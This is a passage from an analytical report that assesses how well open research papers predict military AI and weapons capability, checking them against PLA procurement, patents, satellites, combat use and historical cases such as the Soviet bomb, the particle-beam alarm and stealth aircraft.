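or about 0.2 percent. That looks like strong evidence that something has changed. But an analyst who watches 200 such groups should expect 200 × 0.0023, or about 0.46, drops of this size each year. One will appear about every two years even if no group has changed anything.

If the analyst required a group to fall to one paper or none, chance alone would produce a false alarm among the 200 groups only about once in 60 years. But this stricter rule would miss a group that moved most of its work into secret projects and kept publishing three harmless papers a year. Breit's committee let harmless papers through in this way.

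The simple model also assumes that papers arrive independently and that the database is complete. But groups often finish several papers from one project at once, which makes yearly counts vary more, and databases take months to add new papers. The table shows how each problem changes the result for a group that published three papers.

| Situation | Papers expected | Chance of three or fewer | Such drops a year among 200 groups |
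|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Poisson model | 12 | 0.2% | about 0.5 |
| Output varies more (variance twice the average) | 12 | 1.8% | 3 or 4 |
| Database has only 60 percent of the year's papers | 7.2 | 7.2% | about 14 |

A small group can't be tested on a single year. If it normally publishes three papers a year, it will publish none in about 5 percent of years, so about ten of 200 such groups would be silent in any given year. The analyst has to wait for a second empty year or combine the group with others in the same field.

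If chance is an unlikely explanation, the analyst should check the innocent ones:

- **Database delay or gaps.** Did other groups' papers fall at the same time? The apparent collapse of Chinese publishing in OpenAlex came from a missing supplier. Running the search again six months later, or trying Wanfang, a rival Chinese database that is also free to search, will often settle the question.
- **A new name.** The institute may have merged or changed its name, or its authors may be using a cover name. Searching for the authors individually will usually find them.
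- **A change of fashion.** If the same people now publish on language models, they have probably followed the money or the excitement. If they have stopped publishing on anything, secrecy is more likely, though they may have retired or moved to a company.
- **New rules on cooperation.** A group that wrote half its papers with Americans may have lost those partners since the Pentagon's audit of universities in August 2026.

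These checks matter more than the exact probability. Suppose that in a typical year one of the 200 groups moves into classified work, four others change their names or disappear from the database, and an average of 0.46 fall silent by chance. The analyst will see about 5.5 silent groups, and each has about an 18 percent chance of having moved into classified work. If the checks find the four renamed or missing groups, the chance for any group still silent rises to about 69 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real share of innocent cases may well be higher.

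An analyst using this test should decide which groups and subject to track, and how large a drop counts, before looking at the latest year. Otherwise it is easy to find a gap somewhere and invent a reason why it matters. Even a silence that passes every check supports only the kind of conclusion Flerov could draw, that someone thinks the work is worth hiding.

### Publicity meant to impress

Authors and governments can also make work look better than it is. Soon after the Second World War, Time magazine described a report from Paris that the Soviet Union had "infra-cosmic" rays that could explode any atom bomb from 12 miles away. Time suggested that a nervous Kremlin may have planted the story, but gave no proof. No such ray existed, and the Soviet Union did not test an atom bomb of its own until August 1949.

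If American planners had believed the story, they might have doubted that their bombs would work, which would have helped Moscow a great deal at no expense. Countries that are behind have the strongest incentive to exaggerate, so a bold claim may be a sign of weakness. A country that is ahead can gain by understating its abilities, because a rival who underestimates it will spend less on defence.

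Most exaggeration today is more modest, like the newspaper headline about AI ending human pilots' hopes, which was based on simulated fights. A newspaper may write such a headline without prompting from the laboratory, and the original paper is usually more careful. An analyst should therefore find the paper behind a press story and treat the story by itself as evidence of what someone wanted readers to believe.

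The most useful question about a claim is how difficult or risky it would be to make if it were false. A government can easily plant a newspaper story. Publishing made-up results in a paper is riskier if the data are public, because others can repeat the work. Published model weights are harder still to fake, since anyone can test the model within hours. Film of a weapon hitting a target falls somewhere in between, because the film seldom shows how many attempts failed or whether the crew knew where the target would be.

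## Checking papers against purchases, patents and weapons in use

An author may risk little by publishing a claim, but an armed force spends money when it orders a product and risks lives when it uses one in combat. Analysts therefore check claims in papers against purchases, patents and the systems units already use. These records have gaps too, and some figures that seem to confirm one another come from the same estimate.

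### What the PLA asks for

The PLA posts around 25,000 notices a day on its procurement website, according to Cheung and Lau (2025) in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Few concern AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 for *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study. They found the requests using keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. They counted any request that might involve AI, hardware for AI, or the collection and processing of data, so the total includes ordinary equipment such as licence-plate readers for military base gates.

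Finding ships and submarines is one of the main themes in the PLA's requests. Units asked for software that combines reports from several sensors to track ships, and for programs that recognise underwater targets from sonar data or help torpedoes home in on them. Other units wanted to chart normal ocean noise and predict water temperature, which sonar operators need to know to notice anything unusual. For space, units requested algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit and orientation, and to let satellites in low orbits watch those in higher ones. They also sought decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest courses of action to commanders. One of these had to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

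Much of this list matches subjects that appeared in the PLA's papers several years earlier. Murdick and colleagues found that the Chinese air force's most active research cluster in 2010–2019 was about combining uncertain reports from different sensors, and many of the requests from 2023 and 2024 concern the same problem. Requests for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter fit the Rocket Force's published interest in target recognition. But the match is only weak evidence that papers help predict purchases, because a navy that expects to face American submarines would ask for better sonar whatever its scientists had published.

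The papers and the purchase requests differ most on language. Murdick and colleagues found few papers on language processing, but in 2023 and 2024 PLA units asked for translation of Ukrainian and English documents, systems that scan news and social media for signs of unrest, and software that makes and detects deepfakes. The older papers predate modern language models, so they contained little sign of this demand.

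Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and has low expectations for each one. A supplier with six months can adapt a published method but would struggle to invent a new one, so these small projects may be among the fastest ways to turn an open paper into a military prototype.

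Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They think the PLA posts requests publicly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry, so the collection probably leans toward software, cameras and other things such companies sell. A request also doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product.

An analyst also can't compare the number of requests with the number of papers on a subject such as submarine detection, because Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by subject. Many requests covered several tasks or gave too little detail. Some of the space requests use a Chinese word that can mean either a military target or an object. The documents are no longer online, and the study cites none of them individually, so outsiders can't check how the team interpreted them.

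### Who wins the contracts

An award is better evidence than a request because a supplier has agreed to deliver something. An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, in which 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, the state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any company.

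McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations with at least two awards. About a quarter of the notices in the full collection list no price, so the totals in the table are too low.

| Type of winner | Total value | Average contract | Notices without a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
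| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

Some of the institutions that lead in papers also do well in contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks first in 30 of ASPI's technologies. Together with its affiliates, it won 92 contracts, more than any other research institution. The Seven Sons won 114 between them, including one for software to reassign tasks within a swarm of underwater drones. But universities and institutes received only about 11 percent of the money in the table. The companies that deliver equipment are often not the institutions that write the papers, so an analyst who ranked suppliers by papers would overweight universities. The PLA's own universities, such as NUDT, are part of the customer, so a list of suppliers is of little use for assessing them.

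Contracts also improve on the lists of suspect institutions that analysts use to decide which papers are military, because a contract connects a university to a particular piece of military work rather than rating the university as a whole. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI's tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk, rated 14 as medium or low, and left out eight, so an analyst using only the higher ratings would have missed 22. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings.

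Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. iFlytek Digital, which is closely tied to a leading Chinese speech-recognition firm, won 20, the most of any of these companies. PIESAT, another leading winner, sells satellite images, drones and target-recognition software. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the Rocket Force a medium-sized armed drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the few cases where public evidence links a supplier to a system in service, and that evidence comes from a sale and observed flights rather than research papers.

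The number of award notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value rose 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues are missing notices from January to April 2023, so they can't compare full years. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. For comparison, the US Army asked for $726 million for small drones alone in its 2026 budget, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* The public notices cover only a fraction of what the PLA buys, so China's total spending on military AI could be higher than US spending on small drones.

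### DeepSeek in Chinese military work

*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation by Baptista and Potkin (2025), reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records from about two years. A dozen tenders from PLA bodies in 2025 indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek, and private companies won most of the contracts.

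*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, describes similar requests. One from August 2025 was for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China, for modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that such documents don't show how widely the PLA uses American chips or has adopted military AI.

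This evidence matters because papers by military authors would have given little warning of it. A commercial company developed the model, and the PLA could use it as soon as the weights were public. Military researchers wrote papers about how to use it only after that.

Some of those papers make doubtful claims. Cheung and Lau describe one that puts DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also implausible, since the planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. The speed also doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

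Other military researchers were more critical. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. They wrote that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes also complained of variable delays and of tests too small to support firm conclusions.

Buying doesn't guarantee delivery either. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds servers around Huawei chips, was one of the biggest winners of DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA barred it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents, according to a Diplomat article reposted by QOSHE. The known misconduct concerns its bids, not its products, but an analyst who had counted its contracts as evidence of fielded AI would have reason to recheck them.

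### What patents add

A patent application names an owner and must explain the invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it, so it can reveal a step between a paper and a product. But many inventors never build what they patent, and companies may prefer to keep a method secret. China and the United States can also keep patents with military uses secret.

Patents cite the research they build on, so an analyst can trace a published method to later inventions. Kalluri and colleagues did this for computer vision in a 2025 *Nature* article and found that the number of papers linked to later surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Part of that rise reflects the growth of the field, and surveillance is not the same as military use. An analyst could still use the method to study target recognition, by checking whether papers on ships in radar images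 are cited in arms manufacturers' patents or only in other papers.

The Chinese patents in the Reuters review cover the same subjects as the published papers. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose targets among small, slow, low-flying aircraft. In June 2025 the Rocket Force's engineering university applied for one on detecting targets in remote-sensing images. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, describes PLA patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and produce intelligence reports.

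Agreement between papers and patents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same universities produce both. If a professor publishes a method and then patents it, the paper and the patent are evidence of only one project. Patents from a manufacturer such as CETC would be a better check, especially if they cited a university's paper.

Patents sometimes contain details that papers omit. Reuters found 35 patent applications from NUDT and the Seven Sons that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 AI patent applications that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers at these institutions were therefore still relying heavily on American hardware, or at least naming it in their applications. Reuters couldn't tell whether they had bought the chips before the United States restricted exports in 2022. A missile or drone might also carry different chips from those used to train its model in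 a laboratory.

### Satellites and parades

Papers and equipment are easiest to compare in remote sensing, because other countries can track satellites from the ground. China has more than 510 satellites with optical, radar or radio sensors suitable for reconnaissance, out of 1,189 in all, according to SatNews (2025), which takes its figures from the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese armed forces. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) cites the same report for a tripling of the reconnaissance fleet between 2018 and January 2024. U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, still gives "510+" although its total for all Chinese payloads in orbit is 1,506, so the reconnaissance figure may be old. The three publications should count as one source.

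Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *China's Growing Armada Of Spy Satellites Is Pushing Space Force*, cite a 2022 Pentagon estimate that the PLA ran about half of the world's reconnaissance systems in space. That is close to China's 47 percent share of remote-sensing papers, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the paper share includes work on crop monitoring and the Pentagon estimate includes satellites that listen for radio signals. Both figures still support the conclusion that China has invested heavily in observing the Earth.

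Counting satellites doesn't show how sharp their images are or how quickly an image reaches a missile crew. The Space Force writes that the PLA "benefits from" these satellites, which doesn't specify how many it owns or controls. Comparing them with US satellites is harder still because the US National Reconnaissance Office keeps much about its current fleet secret. The office flew optical, radar and signals satellites during the Cold War, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026).

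Government assessments can also draw on the publications an analyst wants to check. In its discussion of electronic warfare, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that Chinese scientists claimed in early 2024 that they could monitor the whole electromagnetic spectrum in real time. An analyst who finds the scientists' paper and then cites the Pentagon report to confirm it still has only one source.

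China's parade in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. A parade can show that a vehicle has been built, but not how much of the driving or flying its software does, or whether units have trained with it. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul warn that Chinese state media may oversell such systems, but argue from procurement documents that the PLA "is delivering". Their example is that the PLA is developing swarms that can coordinate attacks, which doesn't show that it has delivered them. Their own earlier study of the procurement requests found no evidence on whether suppliers' products worked or entered service.

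### Systems in combat

The United States has used AI in war more than would be expected from its share of papers. Its Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines images and other intelligence and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system was reportedly using Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, at the time.

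This is strong evidence that the United States has fielded Maven, but it reveals little about the system's accuracy. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Without those findings, outsiders can't tell how many targets Maven identified correctly or how many strikes the staff would have planned without it.

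Israel's best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army knew that roughly one in ten of these identifications was wrong. The army replied that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. An analyst studying papers on target recognition would have had no reason to expect this evidence, which came from people who had used the system.

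The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, tactical drones (unarmed reconnaissance aircraft as well as attack drones) cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and supply 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025. Molloy's study draws on 38 interviews, mostly with Ukrainian and Australian drone specialists, so her sources may have rated the drones' importance highly.

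The 80 percent figure is a poor measure of military AI, because a person still flies most of these drones through a video link. In some of them, software takes over at the end of the flight, which is called terminal guidance. The pilot selects a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps steering toward it. Both Russia and Ukraine have added this feature to some drones, but there are no public figures on how many strikes depend on it. Some drones avoid the jamming problem without any AI by unwinding a fibre-optic cable behind them.

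Turkey is known for the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted drone that Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in 2020 and Ukraine used against Russian forces in 2022. It shows that Turkey can build effective aircraft, but a person controls its weapons. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, would be better evidence of autonomy. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used such drones, which could attack without a data link to the operator. The experts didn't establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked without a person choosing the target, and the manufacturer says it requires an operator.

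### A comparison by country

The table compares the evidence for six countries. The publication entries for Ukraine, Israel and Turkey are rough judgements, not results from a single study.

| Country | Publication standing | Procurement signs | Fielded systems | Combat use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | First in most fields; 47% of remote-sensing papers | Over 9,000 AI-related requests and 2,857 awards in 2023–24 | Over 510 reconnaissance-capable satellites; TB-001 drones | No major war since 1979 | Good on effort and aims, poor on performance |
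| United States | Usually second; 9% of remote-sensing papers | $726 million request for small drones; agreements with eight AI companies | Maven; reconnaissance satellites | Iran, 2026 | Good on use, poor on accuracy |
| Russia | Small; 688 AI articles in Schmid's test | Purchases of Chinese satellite images | Attack drones, some with terminal guidance | Ukraine, since 2022 | Good on drones, poor on how much they rely on AI |
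| Ukraine | Small | Over 500 companies making small attack drones in 2025 | The same kinds of drone; Delta, a battlefield information system | Daily since 2022 | The fullest record, much of it from Ukrainian sources |
| Israel | Small in total, high for its population | Little in public | Gospel and Lavender | Gaza, since 2023 | Good on use, disputed on accuracy |
| Turkey | Middling | Foreign orders for the TB2 | TB2 and Kargu-2 | Libya, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, partly by buyers | Good on drones, poor on autonomy |

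China and the United States rank first and second in papers, and both have large reconnaissance fleets, so paper counts and weapons broadly match. Iran's drones are another case where strong research and weapons went together. But paper counts don't match combat experience. China has the least recent experience of war, while Ukraine, which publishes little, has more experience with armed drones than any country except Russia.

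### Why papers and use part company

Imports explain some of the gap. According to the U.S. Space Force, Russian private military companies bought images from Spacety, a Chinese satellite company, to support their operations in Ukraine, gaining a capability without contributing to research on it. Ukraine relied heavily on Chinese commercial drones and parts, and its manufacturers are now replacing these with their own. Counting the countries that have a weapon doesn't show which of them have the underlying skill either. Molloy writes that more than 40 countries had armed drones in 2024 and that 118 have them today, a jump that suggests the two figures use different definitions.

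An armed force can also obtain years of research in one purchase through commercial software, as when the PLA adopts DeepSeek or an American command runs Claude. But it can lose access quickly. By early March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, the US government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work. Nobody could have predicted that decision from changes in American research.

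In wartime, new methods go into use faster than journals can publish them. Molloy writes that Ukrainian and Russian innovation cycles take weeks. In 2023 small attack drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz radio bands, and within about two years their frequencies ranged from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. An article on jamming the original bands might have passed peer review just as pilots were abandoning them. Wartime engineers also have little reason to write papers, and publishing a method would help the enemy defeat it.

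Secrecy probably matters most for the United States and Israel, whose most capable systems come from companies and intelligence units that don't publish their methods. It also affects China, but how much is harder to judge because China has fought no recent war that would have revealed a hidden capability.

Papers also reveal almost nothing about organisation, and an armed force with excellent recognition software could still be too poorly organised to use drones well. The Pentagon reports that China's leadership had removed or was investigating eight of the 42 military members chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022. It expects short-term disruption but thinks the purge might improve the PLA in the long run. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul say that using drones well depends on training operators quickly, planning attacks and not shooting down one's own aircraft.

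### No agreed measure

Researchers have no agreed measure of military AI capability, so nobody can calculate how closely it correlates with the number of papers a country publishes. Analysts can count the papers, although the ranking of countries changes with the counting method.

Any stand-in largely determines the answer. Suppose six countries rank from 1 to 6 by papers, and rank 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 by reconnaissance satellites. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, when two orders are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. Its formula is

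ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. Here Σd² is 2, so ρ is 0.94, and papers seem an excellent guide. Now suppose the same countries rank 6, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 1 by strikes with AI-guided weapons. Σd² is 60 and ρ is −0.71, so papers seem to point the wrong way.

These ranks are invented, but real rankings have the same problem. A ranking based on satellites favours rich countries, which also publish a lot, and one based on strikes favours countries at war. With only six countries, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the second one, in either direction, about one time in seven. Adding more countries would help only if analysts had reliable figures for them, and most countries reveal much less than these six.

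A direct measure would capture something narrower than "military AI capability", such as the share of enemy vehicles that a system identifies correctly under camouflage and jamming, or the time between detecting a ship and sending its position to a missile crew. Armed forces that have been at war may have such figures, but they have good reason to keep them secret. The PLA would have to get them from exercises, which its own researchers consider too small and mild to stand in for combat.

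## How past readings of open research turned out

Even without an agreed measure of capability, analysts can check what happened when people drew military conclusions from open research in the past. The same questions apply to every case:

- What did the papers show, and did readers draw a conclusion about effort, aims or working weapons?
- What happened, and how many years later?
- Did the papers concern the technology that an armed force went on to use?
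- How much of the answer came from other intelligence, such as satellite photographs or spies?

### Soviet nuclear physics, read after the bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, astonished many American officials. In 1948 the CIA had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953. Some years after the test, two RAND researchers, the Russia specialist Melville Ruggles and the nuclear intelligence specialist Arnold Kramish, went back to Soviet scientific journals that had sat almost untouched in the Library of Congress. Time magazine reported their findings.

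Soviet physicists had kept pace with physicists elsewhere until the war. They estimated that a splitting uranium atom releases two to four neutrons, while Americans estimated one to three. Flerov and a colleague made their 1940 discovery about uranium before American experimenters, who were trying to make it too. Leningrad had the first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, on the European continent, and the Soviets were building another that would have been three times as powerful as the world's largest, at Berkeley. Ruggles and Kramish concluded that the surprising thing about the Soviet bomb was how long it had taken.

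Later readers of the Soviet papers were right about Soviet skill, but they already knew that the bomb existed. Kramish had also worked on the Manhattan Project, according to Reed and Kramish's account of a 1996 conference, so he knew which measurements a bomb designer needs. A reader in 1940 would have had neither advantage and could not have worked out when the Soviets would have a bomb. The German invasion of 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research, which resumed in 1943 only on a laboratory scale. The first Soviet bomb also copied an American design that spies had supplied. The papers help explain why Soviet scientists could use the stolen information, but they don't reveal the theft.

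In 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test within days, so the discovery did not depend on open research. Kramish (1957), in *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, later reconstructed the secret phase of the Soviet project and dated its first reactor to 1947. According to the Nuclear Museum, the reactor first ran on 25 December 1946, so his date was late by about a year at most.

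### The particle-beam alarm

In May 1977 the trade journal *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was developing a weapon that would destroy American warheads with a beam of atomic particles. The story drew on the work of Major General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977) lists Keegan's sources as satellites, published Soviet papers on high-energy physics, and visits between Soviet and Western physicists.

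The satellites had found an unexplained site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. A panel of scientists advising the air force rejected the idea that the Soviets were testing a beam weapon there, because the technology had too many unsolved problems. Keegan's physicists then worked through those problems and reported that Soviet scientists had already solved them all. But a weapon would have needed success in seven areas of physics at once. If each success were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all seven would be about 21 percent. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, similarly objected that one worst-case assumption may be right, but a conclusion that depends on a whole group of them never is.

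The CIA, the defence secretary and President Carter all denied there had been a breakthrough. The question remained open until September 1992, when Americans toured the site and learned that Soviet engineers had used it to test nuclear rocket engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares the interpretations with the facts.

| What American intelligence observed | Keegan's interpretation | What it was |
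|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long with walls 10 feet thick | Accelerator and power sources | A test hall for three reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, underground | Stores for energy from nuclear explosions | Liquid-hydrogen tanks |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for making a vacuum in the beam tubes | Supplies for the hydrogen tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
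| Large hydrogen flames | Tests of the beam weapon | Tests of the rocket reactors |

The doubters had proposed about 20 other explanations. One of them, a reactor test site for commercial uses, was close. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested rockets. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme, and the Soviet Union had not announced one. Pike adds that the link to beam weapons was not entirely wrong, because Soviet scientists also used a reactor there to test ideas for lasers.

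The papers were good evidence that Soviet physicists were strong in the relevant fields, but Keegan himself inferred the link between those fields and this site, and he was wrong. According to Pike, the resulting alarm led to the political push for a large American laser programme, which began in 1978 and later became part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

### Counting Soviet engineers from their papers

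A year after the alarm, *Pulsed-Power Research and Development in the USSR* (Kassel, 1978), a RAND report for DARPA, examined the same field more carefully. It covered Soviet work on storing energy and releasing it in very short bursts, a technology needed for both beam weapons and nuclear fusion experiments. Kassel used literature published since 1960 to identify 11 core institutes and list their authors by name, subject and years of activity.

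He then estimated how many people worked in the field. He counted about 120 active authors at the core institutes in 1975 and added half as many for other institutes. He rounded the total of 180 to "close to 200" and multiplied by ten, because in his experience institutes that build prototypes employ about ten professional and technical staff for every author. That gave nearly 2,000 people.

The estimate depends heavily on one event. Forty of the 120 authors worked at the Yefremov Institute in Leningrad and began publishing in 1974, when the institute released a large set of papers for a US–Soviet seminar on fusion power. Without the seminar, Kassel would have counted 80 core authors, and the same method would have given about 1,200 people. A staff ratio of five to one instead of ten to one would have halved either estimate.

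Kassel also inferred that censorship was growing, because the gap between the number of active authors and the number of papers was widening while the number of co-authors per paper showed no rise. He counted authors as active from the year before their first paper to the year after their last. This rule can widen the gap without any censorship. Suppose each author writes only one paper, alone. Each counts as active for three years, so a field that produces 10 papers a year has 30 active authors, and a field that produces 20 has 60. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 because the field has grown.

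He wrote that the literature alone could not prove the work was meant for beam weapons, but he thought it "highly probable" that some of it was. His reasons were that the planned energy levels were higher than fusion research needed, that engineers were working hard to make the equipment smaller and lighter, and that papers seldom gave the rate at which switches could fire repeatedly, which would matter in a weapon.

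Later visits supported Kassel's view of the effort. In 1989, 20 American scientists and engineers saw several installations that had been closed to foreigners, and Kristiansen, Guenther and Thompson (1990), in *On the Road to Tomsk*, report examples of exceptional capabilities. At least five of the institutes on the group's route were among Kassel's 11.

The clearest military link was one that Kassel could not have recognised. He lists an A. I. Pavlovskiy, who worked on compressing magnetic fields with explosives, among the authors whose institutes he could not identify. *From Swords to Plowshares*, by Younger, Fowler and colleagues, lists an Alexander Pavlovskii as a co-author and describes joint experiments that Los Alamos began in 1992 with the institute in Sarov that designed the first Soviet nuclear weapons. This is almost certainly the same man, so a missing address was probably a better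 clue to military work than any published address.

Analysts never found the weapon programme itself in the journals. In an August 1981 note, one of two listed by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, they were still using open publications to investigate its "possible existence". In *Soviet Free-Electron Laser Research*, Kassel (1985) found that Soviet theory in this other field with possible weapons uses was outstanding, but that the published experiments did not match it. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States ever fielded a beam weapon that could stop missiles.

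### A Soviet theory in American aircraft

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book on how objects scatter radio waves. Engineers already had a way to estimate an aircraft's radar reflection. They treated each point on its surface as part of an endless flat plane, worked out the electric current that a radar wave would produce there, and added up the waves that all these currents send back. The method is least accurate near edges, where the surface stops. Ufimtsev wrote the current as

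J = J₀ + J₁,

where J₀ is the current from the older method and J₁ is the extra current near an edge, and he showed how to calculate the effect of J₁.

The correction matters most for an aircraft designed to avoid radar. Its panels tilt so that they reflect most of the energy away from the radar, and much of what still returns comes from the edges. The correction makes little difference for an ordinary aircraft, because reflections from flat and rounded surfaces are much stronger than those from the edges.

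The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated the book. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, read the translation and saw that he could calculate a design's radar reflection before anyone built it. He put the idea into a computer program called Echo 1, according to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser*. The program could calculate in only two dimensions, so designers used flat facets instead of smooth curves, according to DARPA. DARPA chose Lockheed to build two demonstrator aircraft. The F-117 stealth aircraft that followed entered service in 1983, 21 years after the book was published.

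Accounts differ on how old the paper was when Overholser found it. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, says nine years in a memoir quoted by Greenspun (2016) in *History of Stealth Aircraft*, but by the mid-1970s the paper was about 13 years old. Nine years would fit the date of the translation, since the contract number on the American edition of Ufimtsev (1962), *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, appears to date from 1971.

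An analyst who took Ufimtsev's book as a sign of future Soviet stealth aircraft would have been wrong, because the Soviet Union never fielded one. The United States had a stronger reason to build them. According to CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many American-made aircraft over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. American laboratories had also worked for decades on materials that absorb radar waves, so Ufimtsev's theory was one of several contributions to American stealth aircraft. In this case, reading Soviet research gave useful ideas to an engineer with a design problem.

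### Batteries, jet engines and hypersonic missiles

China leads in both battery research and battery manufacturing, which ASPI's supporters can cite, but the papers may have followed the industry's success as much as they contributed to it. ASPI's first report credited China with nearly two thirds of the high-impact papers on electric batteries in 2018–2022, and Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells. The Chinese company CATL had already become the largest maker of electric-car batteries in 2017, before the period that ASPI counted. One of the main types of battery that Chinese factories make, lithium iron phosphate, came out of a University of Texas laboratory in the 1990s, so, as with stealth, the idea was published outside the country that used it most.

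Jet engines are the opposite case. In the same report, China had 48.49 percent of high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company, and early versions of its J-20 fighter used Russian ones. Much of the difficulty is in manufacturing. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so makers cast each one as a single crystal with cooling channels inside. Companies learn to do this reliably through years of production and seldom publish how.

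ASPI used the same 48.49 percent share of papers to support a claim about weapons. Its category covers advanced aircraft engines "including hypersonics", and it noted that a Chinese hypersonic test in August 2021 had reportedly surprised American intelligence. The same share therefore coincided with a success in missiles and a lag in jet engines, and an analyst who saw only that number could not have known which to expect.

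The papers are also a poor match for the weapon. China's DF-17 missile, shown at a parade in October 2019, uses a rocket to accelerate a glide vehicle that then flies without an engine, so research on heat-resistant materials and control would bear on it more directly than research on engines. ASPI's papers date from 2018–2022, but American officials had been reporting Chinese glide-vehicle flights since 2014. The early warning came from tracking those flights rather than counting papers. ASPI's later data go back two decades and would allow a fairer test, but only if the papers were on the right subject.

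Russia publishes far less than China or the United States, but it announced in December 2019 that its Avangard glide vehicle had entered service.

### Iran's drones

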